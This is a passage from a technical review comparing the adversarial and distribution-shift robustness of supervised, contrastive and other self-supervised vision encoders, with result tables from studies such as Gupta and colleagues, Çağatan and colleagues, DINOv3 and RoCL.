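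Gupta and colleagues then tried to remove the false negatives without labels by dropping any negative whose cosine similarity to the anchor exceeded a threshold. Because features are unreliable early in training, the threshold started at 0.99 and fell gradually to 0.7. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, which closed about half the gap to supervised contrastive training and was slightly above the accuracy of cross-entropy training.

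This is the best evidence that false negatives cause some of the weakness, because it comes from changing them rather than only comparing finished models. But dropping the most similar negatives also removes the ones that push hardest on the anchor, so it changes more than the number of false negatives. Two older methods for handling false negatives gave higher clean accuracy (94.9% and 95.1%, against 93.5%) but only 14.7% and 15.1% under AutoAttack. So a method can repair most of the damage that false negatives do to clean accuracy and still leave the network almost as easy to attack.

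The pattern also appeared in video. On UCF101, a set of clips of human actions, a contrastive method called TCLR classified 75.5% of clean clips correctly, compared with 59.4% for a supervised network. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, TCLR fell to 4.0% and the supervised network to 12.6%, so TCLR was less robust in both absolute accuracy and relative drop.

### Downloaded ImageNet models

For ImageNet, Gupta and colleagues tested existing models, whose augmentations and training lengths differed. They used much smaller bounds:

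| Model | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 0.25/255 | PGD, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 0.25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 76.7% | 38.2% | 28.2% | 0.7% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 69.0% | 24.3% | 10.9% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 75.3% | 23.4% | 11.7% | 0.2% | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 74.6% | 39.4% | 32.6% | 1.9% | 17.3% |
| Transformer, supervised | 81.1% | 61.4% | 59.6% | 27.5% | 47.0% |
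| Transformer, MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 46.7% | 39.9% | 2.4% | 27.9% |
| Transformer, DINO | 78.0% | 58.4% | 58.0% | 14.1% | 51.5% |

The ResNet results fit the theory. SimCLR and SwAV, which both favour an even spread, were less accurate than the supervised network under every attack. BYOL, which uses no negatives, was more accurate than the supervised network under every attack, so these results don't suggest that training without labels is harmful in general.

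The transformer results fit this pattern less well. DINO also trains without negatives and did better than MoCo v3, but it did worse than the supervised transformer in five of the six attack settings.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar ordering for common corruptions at the mildest severity. SimCLR's average drop was 33% larger than the supervised network's and SwAV's was 12% larger, while BYOL's was about the same. SimCLR performed well under changes in brightness and contrast, which its augmentations include.

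### A broader comparison with the opposite result

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, concluded that self-supervised models are generally more robust to attack than supervised ones on ImageNet. They compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50s with one supervised ResNet-50, using 34 attack settings. In 18 of these, the attacker computes a separate change for each image. The other 16 are universal perturbations, in which a single fixed change has to work on every image. The table gives accuracy averaged over each group:

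| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Per-image attacks | Universal attacks | All attacks | Overall drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 34.0% | 47.8% | 40.5% | 46% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 32.9% | 45.8% | 38.9% | 48% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 33.1% | 41.3% | 37.0% | 48% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 33.1% | 40.2% | 36.5% | 49% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 26.6% | 38.3% | 32.1% | 53% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 27.3% | 41.9% | 34.2% | 55% |
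| Supervised | 76.1% | 31.4% | 38.0% | 34.5% | 55% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 27.9% | 37.8% | 32.6% | 57% |

Four of the seven self-supervised models clearly did better than the supervised one. The other three, DINO, SimCLR and SwAV, had slightly lower average accuracy under attack than the supervised model, so the results don't support the paper's statement that self-supervised models are "consistently" more robust.

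The MoCo v3 results are the main difficulty for Gupta and colleagues' account. MoCo v3 uses negatives, and therefore has false negatives, yet it ranked first in every average. DINO uses no negatives and had the largest drop under per-image attacks, at 64%. Çağatan and colleagues also measured distances between and within classes on CIFAR-10, with frozen and fine-tuned encoders, but these distances did not explain which models were more robust.

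Three versions of MoCo show how much robustness can vary among methods that all use negatives:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Drop, per-image attacks | Drop, universal attacks | Overall drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 60.6% | 66% | 77% | 71% |
| MoCo v2 | 67.7% | 64% | 39% | 52% |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 54% | 36% | 46% |

Çağatan and colleagues credit most of the improvement from v1 to v2 to the two-layer projection head, and the improvement from v2 to v3 to the predictor and larger batches. The projection head could plausibly have this effect, because if it can transform features more freely, the loss may spread out the head's outputs without spreading the encoder's features as much. But v2 also added blurring to the augmentations, and no experiment changed the head alone.

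Longer training doesn't explain v3's advantage. After 100 passes over ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 68.9%, close to v2's, and its overall drop was already down to 48%. Batch size also looks like a weak explanation, at least judging by BYOL, whose overall drop was 49% with batches of 128 images and 50% with batches of 512.

Self-supervised encoders had a less consistent advantage in tasks other than classification. For segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, Çağatan and colleagues froze the encoders and measured the overlap between predicted and true regions. On the Pascal VOC photographs, attacks cut the supervised model's score by 78% and the self-supervised models' scores by 73% to 76%. On the Cityscapes street scenes, the supervised model's score fell least, by 74%, compared with 75% to 84% for the self-supervised models. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the attacks mainly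 exploit the segmentation layers added on top of the encoder.

The self-supervised encoders had more of an advantage in object detection. With frozen encoders on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, the supervised model lost 67% of its score and the others lost 50% to 60%. On a smaller dataset for finding people, the supervised model ranked in the middle with a frozen encoder and last when training adjusted all the weights.

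### Why the two studies disagree

The studies got nearly the same results where they ran the same test. Under FGSM at 0.25/255, both measured 39.4% for BYOL and 24.3% for SimCLR, and their supervised ResNet-50s scored 38.2% and 38.8%. They disagree mostly because they differ in which other attacks and models they included.

Universal perturbations account for about three-quarters of MoCo v3's six-point lead over the supervised model in the overall average. Under per-image attacks the lead is only 2.6 points, and SimCLR and SwAV fall below the supervised model, as Gupta and colleagues found. A model that resists one fixed change applied to every image may still be easy to fool with a change computed for each image.

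Averaging over attacks also hides how badly a model can fail. One of the 34 settings changes a single pixel and lowered the supervised model's accuracy by less than 3 points. Two others search for a small change without keeping it within a fixed bound, and they left every model at or close to 0%. An average of 34.5% therefore depends heavily on how many weak attacks the researchers included, and it doesn't estimate the model's accuracy against an attacker who can choose the most effective method.

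FGSM can even reverse a ranking when the bound changes. Çağatan and colleagues trained linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 on the frozen ImageNet encoders and found:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Supervised | Seven self-supervised encoders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 91.0% to 94.7% |
| FGSM, 0.25/255 | 42.8% | 19.4% to 37.9% |
| FGSM, 1/255 | 29.7% | 47.5% to 59.9% |
| PGD with 20 steps, 1/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

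Under FGSM, the supervised model lost the least accuracy at the smaller bound, which seems to support Gupta and colleagues, but the most at the larger one. However, the self-supervised models were more accurate at the larger bound than at the smaller one, and a well-made attack should not get weaker when it is allowed to change the image more. FGSM takes a single step of the full permitted size, so it can step past changes that would have worked. PGD found those changes, and at 1/255 it left the models with too little accuracy to rank them.

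Gupta and colleagues argue that a weak attack such as FGSM is the best test of their theory, because the theory concerns sensitivity to small changes. A strong attack with a very small bound tests the same sensitivity without the risk of overshooting.

The PGD settings differed as well. With a bound of 0.25/255 and 40 steps, PGD reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 10.9% in Gupta and colleagues' test but only to 26.8% in the later one. In the later study, 40 steps of PGD lowered SimCLR's accuracy less than FGSM's single step did, and increasing the steps from 20 to 40 slightly raised every model's accuracy. The step size may have been too large for such a small bound. If so, the later study overstates how well these models resist per-image attacks, perhaps by different amounts for different models.

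Gupta and colleagues tested MoCo v3 only in a transformer, while Çağatan and colleagues compared it with supervised training only in a ResNet-50. Under FGSM at 0.25/255, the MoCo v3 transformer scored 46.7%, below its supervised counterpart's 61.4%, while the MoCo v3 ResNet scored 42.7%, above the supervised ResNet's 38.8%. MoCo v3 can therefore look fragile or robust depending on the architecture and the supervised model it is compared with.

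In Çağatan and colleagues' averages, DINO's overall drop shrank from 55% with a ResNet to 42% with a larger transformer, while MoCo v3's grew from 46% to 51%. They also tested DINOv2 and MAE, and describe neither as consistently strong or weak.

### How much the ranking matters, and how to settle it

Choosing one of these models over another gives little protection against an attacker. In the later study, PGD at 1/255 reduced the supervised ImageNet ResNet-50 to 0.3% accuracy and the best self-supervised one to 1.2%. The differences between transformers were larger at this bound, but it is only an eighth of the usual 8/255. At 8/255, both the supervised and the self-supervised CIFAR-10 networks in Gupta and colleagues' study scored 0.0%. Newer encoders have the same weakness. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) found that DINOv2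 withstood ordinary image edits but not deliberate attacks. In *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025), an attack at 3/255 reduced a small DINOv2 model from 94.9% to 0.0%.

A better-controlled experiment could resolve the disagreement about what contrastive training does to features. Researchers would train one architecture on ImageNet with cross-entropy, supervised contrastive learning, ordinary contrastive learning and BYOL, using identical augmentations, equal training lengths and several random initializations. A fifth version would be contrastive but use labels only to discard false negatives, as Kalantidis and colleagues did. Repeating the contrastive runs with different projection heads and with a predictor would test the explanation drawn from the MoCo versions.

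The attacks should include AutoAttack at several bounds, from well below 0.25/255 up to 8/255, with universal perturbations scored separately. Researchers would also need to measure both *m* and *L*, since an encoder with poorly separated classes can still resist attack if its features move little. If false negatives are the main cause, discarding them should bring ordinary contrastive learning close to supervised contrastive learning at every bound where accuracy is above zero. If the projection head and predictor matter more, changing them should have the larger effect, even with the false negatives left in.

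## The view that data, augmentation and scale matter more than the absence of labels

When a self-supervised encoder is more robust than a supervised one, the two usually differ in more than the use of labels. The self-supervised encoder may be larger, or it may have trained on more images or more varied ones, or for longer and with stronger augmentations. According to this view, those differences explain most of the robustness credited to self-supervision, and a supervised encoder with the same advantages would be about as robust.

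### Current encoders on shifted ImageNet tests

DINOv3, from August 2025, shows how robust an encoder trained without labels can be. Siméoni and colleagues froze it, trained a linear classifier on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and then tested the classifier on other image sets with the same classes:

- ImageNet-R has artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, graffiti, embroidery and origami.
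- ImageNet-Sketch has about 50,000 black-and-white sketches.
- ImageNet-A has unedited photographs from 200 classes, all of which a supervised ResNet-50 misclassified.
- ObjectNet has photographs of objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-C is Hendrycks and Dietterich's test of common corruptions. Its score measures error, so lower is better.

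| Encoder | Learned from | Ordinary ImageNet | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | C (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 86.9% | 79.0% | 19.6 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 87.3% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 81.7% | 66.4% | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO | Images alone | 85.9% | 75.6% | 64.0% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 31.2 |
| Perception Encoder | Images and captions | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 89.0% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
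| SigLIP 2 | Images and captions | 89.1% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 84.6% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
| ViT-22B | Labelled images | 89.5% | 94.3% | – | 83.8% | 74.3% | – |

Some ImageNet-R scores are higher than ordinary accuracy, probably because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes. The ViT-22B scores come from an earlier evaluation with a slightly different procedure, so small differences from that row mean little.

DINOv3 is close to the two caption-trained encoders on most tests and has the lowest error on corrupted images. ViT-22B, which was trained on 3 to 4 billion labelled images, is also very robust. So encoders trained at this scale can become robust with labels, captions or neither.

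The encoders that learned from images alone differ much more from one another. DINOv3 and Web-DINO both have about 7 billion weights, but DINOv3 scores 15 points higher on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Neither used labels, so the absence of labels can't explain that gap. Data may explain part of it. Siméoni and colleagues selected DINOv3's images to cover visual concepts evenly, and they describe Web-DINO's approach as scaling up without curation. But the training recipes also differ.

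DINOv3 improves on DINOv2 by 10 points on ImageNet-R and almost 13 on ObjectNet. Siméoni and colleagues changed the data, network size, training schedule and loss together, so this comparison can't isolate the cause either. DINOv3's pretraining data also included ImageNet's photographs, without their labels. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) describes a newer encoder trained on the same data with the same sampling strategy, and gives a 10% probability of drawing from ImageNet.

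DINOv3's robustness extends to object detection. COCO-O tests detectors on COCO's object classes under six kinds of distribution shift. A detector built on the frozen DINOv3 encoder scored 66.4, against 64.0 for one built on a version of Perception Encoder, although the two were almost equal on ordinary COCO images (65.6 and 65.3).

Newer encoders have appeared since DINOv3. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a linear-probe accuracy of 89.3% on ordinary ImageNet, slightly above DINOv3's, but that score does not measure accuracy on shifted images. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of encoders on ultrasound images, still used DINOv3 as a strong general-purpose baseline in September 2026.

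### Separating labels, data and size

An older study, *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (Goyal, Duval and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to changing one thing at a time. They pretrained the same 693-million-weight convolutional network in several ways, using SwAV for every self-supervised version, and fine-tuned each network on labelled ImageNet photographs before testing it. DINOv3 has long since overtaken these scores, but the differences between them are still informative. The last column averages the four shifted tests.

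| Pretraining | Weights | Ordinary ImageNet | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet | 693 million | 82.1% | 41.0% | 27.7% | 21.6% | 44.1% | 33.6% |
| SwAV, ImageNet | 693 million | 82.9% | 42.8% | 32.0% | 28.0% | 44.7% | 36.9% |
| SwAV, ImageNet-22k | 693 million | 83.9% | 47.8% | 37.9% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| SwAV, 1 billion Instagram images | 693 million | 84.5% | 51.0% | 40.2% | 43.6% | 54.3% | 47.3% |
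| SwAV, 1 billion Instagram images | 10 billion | 85.8% | 56.1% | 45.6% | 52.7% | 60.2% | 53.7% |

Replacing supervised pretraining with SwAV raised the average by 3.3 points. Moving from ImageNet to the Instagram images raised it by another 10.4, and enlarging the network added 6.4. About half of the 3.3 points comes from ImageNet-A, which may favour SwAV because it contains only photographs that a supervised network got wrong. On ObjectNet the gain from SwAV was only 0.6 points.

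These figures support the view, but they don't measure how labels would have affected the results at a larger scale. Goyal and colleagues didn't train a supervised version on ImageNet-22k, a larger collection with many more categories, and the Instagram images had no class labels to train on. The benefit of omitting labels might grow or shrink with more data.

Their other tests separate the effect of data from the effect of size. On photographs of household objects from around the world, the supervised ImageNet network had the correct object among its top five guesses 48.3% of the time for low-income homes. Instagram pretraining raised this to 59.5%, and the 10-billion-weight network reached only 59.7%. Goyal and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of the Instagram images, which came from 192 countries.

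In another test, they looked up the most similar face in a database and checked whether the two people had the same gender. For women with darker skin, the genders matched 58.2% of the time with features from supervised training on ImageNet and 50.3% with features from SwAV training on the same photographs. Pretraining the same network with SwAV on Instagram images instead raised the figure to 78.2%.

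In a much broader comparison, *Battle of the Backbones*, Goldblum, Souri and colleagues (2023) also found that differences in pretraining data can hide the effect of labels. They did more than 1,500 training runs on publicly available encoders. Supervised convolutional and transformer networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, another large version of ImageNet, took the top two places for classification under shift. They attribute this lead mainly to the supervised models' larger pretraining datasets. Among models pretrained on datasets of similar size, the self-supervised and caption-trained ones were better than the supervised ones at classifying both ordinary and shifted images.

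Among ViT-Base models, the self-supervised versions beat the one pretrained with labels on ImageNet but lost to the one pretrained with labels on the larger ImageNet-21k. More data therefore outweighed the benefit of training without labels, though some benefit remained when the datasets were similar in size. That benefit didn't extend to object detection and segmentation, where supervised encoders kept a clear lead. The comparison also relied on downloaded models, which their makers had tuned to different degrees.

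*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels matter in the first stage of pretraining. It started self-supervised training on medical images from weights learned on ImageNet, either with or without labels. ImageNet weights consistently gave better accuracy than random weights, but whether the ImageNet stage had used labels made no statistically significant difference across four methods and 11 datasets (*p* = 0.25). That comparison measured ordinary accuracy, and its confidence interval allows a modest difference in either direction.

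### Why more data doesn't always help

The best-known case for the importance of data concerns CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images and their captions. Its contrastive loss brings each image's features close to those of its caption and pushes them away from those of other captions. CLIP models lost about 6 points on ImageNetV2, half the usual drop. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* tests five possible reasons for this robustness: the amount of data, its distribution, the captions, the text prompts used at test time and the contrastive loss.

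To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with class labels. Under distribution shift, both networks were about as accurate as their ordinary accuracy predicted, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Reusing CLIP's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

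They then tried to match CLIP without training on language. They pretrained SimCLR on about 15 million photographs from YFCC, ignoring the captions. For fine-tuning, they labelled about 1.7 million of the photographs by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift. A CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

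The experiment most relevant to self-supervision tested SimCLR v2, SimSiam and SwAV encoders pretrained on ImageNet. They had little or no effective robustness on natural shifts, so a self-supervised loss alone didn't explain CLIP's robustness. The amount of data didn't explain it either, since earlier work had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. By elimination, Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes from the variety of its images.

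This conclusion depends partly on how one measures effective robustness, as Shi, Carlini and colleagues showed for YFCC models. The controlled CLIP models were also much less accurate than OpenAI's, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. More recent evidence supports the narrower claim about captions. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) trained CLIP and DINO under identical settings except for the captions. CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and DINO scored 66.4%, and they performed similarly on robustness tests such as ImageNetV2.

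If variety helps because the pretraining images resemble the shifted ones, a huge general collection should help less in specialised fields. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, found this when labels were scarce. They froze encoders and trained classifiers on top with small labelled samples, mostly between about 1,000 and 30,000 images. The shifted tests were five versions of ImageNet, wildlife photographs from new cameras (iWildCam), and tissue images from another hospital (Camelyon17). The table gives average accuracy on the shifted images for transformers of the same size:

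| Encoder | Pretraining data | ImageNet shifts | New cameras | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million captioned images | 27.5% | 19.1% | 77.3% |
| Supervised | ImageNet-21k | – | 16.9% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | ImageNet | – | 18.6% | 83.2% |
| MSN | ImageNet, no labels | 22.8% | 19.7% | 78.8% |
| DINO | ImageNet, no labels | 22.0% | 19.8% | 84.3% |

MSN is a self-supervised method that matches a masked view of an image to an unmasked one. The supervised encoders have no score on the low-label ImageNet test because they had already trained on ImageNet's labels.

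No encoder did best on all three datasets. CLIP led on ImageNet, but DINO did better on the wildlife and tissue images despite pretraining on far fewer photographs. More labelled data didn't help on those two datasets, where the supervised encoder pretrained on ImageNet-21k did worse than the one pretrained on ordinary ImageNet. A larger network didn't always help either. A smaller version of MSN scored 20.0% on new cameras and a smaller version of DINO scored 85.1% on the new hospital, each slightly better than any result in the table for that test.

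CLIP can also classify images without labelled examples by comparing each image with the class names. Used this way, its accuracy averaged 57.4% on the ImageNet shifts but was 51.6% on tissue from the new hospital, where guessing gives 50%. Robustness to sketches and cartoons is therefore poor evidence that an encoder will work in another hospital.

### Augmentation and size

Self-supervised methods also differ in their augmentations, which can determine which method looks best. Morningstar, Bijamov and colleagues (2024), in *Augmentations vs Algorithms*, put six methods into a common framework and trained each with five sets of augmentations. With SimCLR's augmentations, SimCLR reached 68.7% on the ImageNet linear probe and DINO 62.4%. With multi-crop, which adds extra small crops, SimCLR reached 71.2% and DINO 78.0%. DINO had the larger network in both comparisons, so size alone doesn't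 explain its lead with multi-crop.

Morningstar and colleagues estimated how much each kind of change contributed to progress between SimCLR and DINO. More varied augmentations accounted for about 5 points, a larger network for a little over 2, and changes to the algorithm for 2.1, 1.8 of which came from the slowly averaged teacher. After tuning, all the methods that used a ResNet-50 performed equally well within the margin of error.

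These experiments measured only ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so they don't show how much of an encoder's robustness comes from augmentation. They do show that published comparisons often fail to separate the effect of an algorithm from that of its augmentations. Robustness studies have the same problem, including those of SimCLR's resistance to noise and of the MoCo versions' resistance to attack.

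The strongest evidence that augmentation doesn't fully explain the advantage of self-supervised encoders is the Camelyon17 experiment by Shi, Torr and colleagues. The advantage there was noisy, but differences in data or augmentation can't account for it because every method used the same images and augmentations.

### A comparison from language

The question takes a different form for language models because even the older methods often learned from unlabelled text. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared transformers such as BERT with older models, many of which used word vectors. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that represents a word, learned from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. The researchers trained each model on one kind of text and tested it on another, such as a different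 genre or reviews of a different type of restaurant.

The transformers usually lost less accuracy. On a task that rates how similar two sentences are, an older recurrent network's score fell by more than 35% under one shift, while the score of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, rose slightly. A BERT model trained on telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 81.4% on new telephone conversations and 82.3% on letters.

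Pretraining data seemed to matter more than model size. RoBERTa was more robust than the large version of BERT, and one of the main differences was that RoBERTa was pretrained on more text. Larger versions of BERT didn't have smaller performance drops than smaller ones. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because the GloVe word vectors learned from about 840 billion tokens and gave less robust models than BERT, which learned from about 3 billion. Neither needed human labels, so the difference probably has more to do with what the models learned to predict and with the transformer, which represents words in context.

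*Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models on partly noisy datasets and found that pretrained transformers gave less robust representations than the older models did. Noisy data is a different problem from changes in genre and topic, so this result doesn't overturn the 2020 findings. Both studies predate today's much larger language models.

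### Why the causes can't be fully separated

Supporters of self-supervision can fairly reply that training without labels makes very large and varied datasets usable. At 20 seconds each, labelling DINOv3's 1,689 million images by hand would take about 9.4 million hours, or roughly 4,700 years for one full-time worker. If the variety of those images made DINOv3 robust, omitting labels contributed indirectly. Fang and colleagues similarly argue that captions make diverse data easier to collect, rather than making models robust directly.

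Whether this reply succeeds depends on the question. A developer choosing how to pretrain an encoder cares about the total benefit, including access to more data, but a researcher asking whether labels themselves make features fragile has to hold the data fixed. The evidence from Goyal and colleagues and from Goldblum and colleagues suggests that training without labels directly improves classification under distribution shift, but by less than better data does.

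Models can also learn from billions of images without self-supervision. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 learned from captions that people had already written, and ViT-22B learned from a huge labelled collection. For ordinary photographs, developers therefore have alternatives to self-supervision that are about as robust. They have fewer in fields such as microscopy and satellite imaging, where images often lack useful text and labelling them takes an expert.

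## The view that resistance to attack has to be trained in, with or without labels

Ordinary networks, whether pretrained with or without labels, drop to about zero accuracy against an attacker who can change every colour value by up to 8/255. More varied pretraining data makes little difference. Supporters of this view conclude that an encoder withstands attack only if it has trained on attacked inputs. They treat labels as a separate choice, because adversarial training can also run without them.

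Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, tested training with and without labels, each with and without adversarial examples, on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18, a small network. They then fitted a linear probe to each of the two encoders trained without labels, using clean, labelled images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
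| With labels, ordinary | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| With labels, adversarial | 81.6% | 44.5% |
| Without labels, ordinary (SimCLR) | 91.3% | 0.6% |
| Without labels, adversarial (RoCL) | 83.7% | 40.3% |

Adversarial training added about 40 points of accuracy under attack, with or without labels, while labels added about four. Tests with the PGD attack overestimated RoCL's robustness, but later tests with stronger attacks showed the same basic pattern.

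### How to attack an encoder without labels

The usual attack searches for the change that raises the classification loss most, so it needs the correct label. Without labels, the attacker can raise the loss of the pretraining task instead. In rotation prediction, the true angle is available, so the attacker can search for the change that makes the network predict the wrong one. In contrastive learning, the attacker searches for changes that make the network match a view of one photograph to a view of another.

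Let *ℓ* be the InfoNCE loss for an anchor view *x*, its positive *x*⁺ and its negatives *x*⁻. The adversarial version is

$$\ell_{\text{adv}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty,\ \|\delta^{+}\|_\infty,\ \|\delta^{-}_k\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\left(x+\delta,\ x^{+}+\delta^{+},\ \{x^{-}_k+\delta^{-}_k\}\right)$$

PGD approximates the maximum as before, with *ℓ* in place of the classification loss. The trainer then adjusts the encoder to lower the loss on the attacked views. Some methods attack every view, as in the formula, and others attack only one.

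Suppose an attack on the earlier invented example of InfoNCE at *τ* = 0.5 lowers the positive's similarity from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises negative A's from 0.6 to 0.7. The positive's probability falls from 49.3% to 31.8%, negative A's rises from 33.1% to 47.5%, and the loss grows from 0.71 to 1.15. The network then matches the anchor to the wrong photograph, and training has to undo this.

An encoder that passes this test has features that change little when an attacker alters the image. It may still be easy to attack, because the loss doesn't use class labels and can leave the classes poorly separated.

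### Adversarial pretext tasks

In *Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Chen, Liu and colleagues applied the idea to three pretext tasks: rotation, jigsaw puzzles and Selfie, which hides patches of an image and has the network pick the right patch for each gap from several candidates. They used no pretraining, pretraining on clean images or pretraining on attacked images, and combined each option with four kinds of fine-tuning. These used either clean or attacked images, and adjusted either all the weights or only the layers added after pretraining.

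Selfie was the best single task. Adversarial pretraining on it, followed by adversarial fine-tuning, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.83 points and clean accuracy by 1.3 points over adversarial training from scratch. But most of the robustness came from the fine-tuning. Pretraining mainly saved time, since the pretrained networks reached their best robust accuracy after 46 to 50 passes of fine-tuning, compared with 99 passes for training from scratch.

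The three tasks left networks open to different attacks, so Chen, Liu and colleagues also combined them. One version trained a shared encoder on all three tasks, with an extra term that encouraged the tasks' losses to respond to different changes in the image, so that a single change would be less likely to defeat every task. The best combined result was 54.64% robust accuracy.

In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) later showed how much this approach depends on fine-tuning. A linear probe on a frozen ResNet-18 encoder pretrained on the combined tasks reached 16.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. After adversarial fine-tuning of all the weights, the same encoder reached 48.1%, compared with 46.2% for a supervised encoder fine-tuned the same way.

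Hendrycks and colleagues had used rotation as an extra loss during supervised adversarial training, not for pretraining. Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, examined how best to do this, again with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Simply rotating all the training images and attacking them made matters worse, lowering accuracy under attack from 44.7% to 36.6%. Keeping the upright images for classification and adding a rotated copy of each for the rotation task worked better, but the results depended on what the program attacked:

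| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 85.5% | 72.1% | 44.7% | 34.6% |
| Rotation added, rotated copies left clean | 86.6% | 73.7% | 44.5% | 33.9% |
| Both sets attacked, using the classification loss | 86.2% | 74.1% | 45.8% | 35.5% |
| Both sets attacked, using both losses | 84.6% | 73.3% | 48.1% | 38.8% |

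All these networks were trained with an attack bound of 8/255. Adding rotation on clean copies helped against weaker attacks but slightly hurt against stronger ones, so a test at a single bound could have shown either a benefit or a harm. Training on attacks against both losses gave the largest gain at 8/255. Jigsaw puzzles worked nearly as well as rotation (47.6%), which suggests that the gain doesn't depend on rotation specifically.

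Kucer and colleagues then tested whether adding adversarial pretraining would help. It improved plain adversarial training by about two points when the pretraining attack limited the overall size of the change, but not at all when the attack limited the change to each pixel value separately. With the best version in the table, pretraining lowered robust accuracy by about one point. These experiments cover one small dataset and used only PGD, but they suggest that the benefits of pretraining and of an auxiliary loss may not be additive.

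In the same networks, resisting attacks and withstanding common corruptions can also conflict. In a version trained with a different kind of bound, adding rotation on clean copies raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 78.4% to 80.2%, while attacking both losses lowered it to 76.5%.

### RoCL

Kim and colleagues used contrastive learning instead of a pretext task. Their method, RoCL, makes two views of a photograph and attacks one of them so that the network confuses it with other photographs. It then treats the attacked view as an additional positive:

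$$L=\ell\left(x,\{x^{+},x^{\text{adv}}\},\{x^{-}\}\right)+\lambda\,\ell\left(x^{\text{adv}},\{x^{+}\},\{x^{-}\}\right)$$

The first term pulls a clean view towards both the other clean view and the attacked one. The second, weighted by *λ*, trains the network to recognise that the attacked view comes from the same photograph.

The result depends heavily on how the program searches for the attack. Attacks that raised the contrastive loss gave the 40.27% in the first table, and attacks that increased the squared distance between the two views' features gave 40.12%. Attacks that only lowered the features' cosine similarity gave 9.30%.

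Training the linear probe itself on adversarial examples raised RoCL's accuracy under PGD to 47.7%, above 44.5% for supervised adversarial training. RoCL also seemed to resist kinds of attack it hadn't trained on. Under an attack that limited the total change across the image, its accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 55.7% for the supervised network.

RoCL looks much less robust under AutoAttack. When Fan and colleagues retested it with a linear probe, it scored 39.5% under PGD but only 28.4% under AutoAttack, while the supervised network fell only from 44.4% to 42.2%. Luo and colleagues later measured 26.1% for RoCL. Kim and colleagues had checked their result by increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps, but this lowered accuracy by only half a point and didn't reveal the weakness. The results under other bounds may be too high for the same reason.

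### ACL and separate normalisation

ACL, short for adversarial contrastive learning, trains on clean and attacked views side by side. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, started with SimCLR and tried three designs. One attacked both views of a photograph, another attacked only one, and the third, called dual stream, used a clean pair and an attacked pair:

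$$L_{\text{ACL}}=\ell(\text{clean pair};\ \theta,\ \beta_{\text{clean}})+\ell_{\text{adv}}(\text{attacked pair};\ \theta,\ \beta_{\text{adv}})$$

Both pairs go through the same weights *θ*, but each has its own batch-normalisation settings *β*. The statistics that batch normalisation relies on differ greatly between clean and attacked images, so one set of settings for both would suit neither. After pretraining and then adversarial fine-tuning on all the CIFAR-10 labels, the results were:

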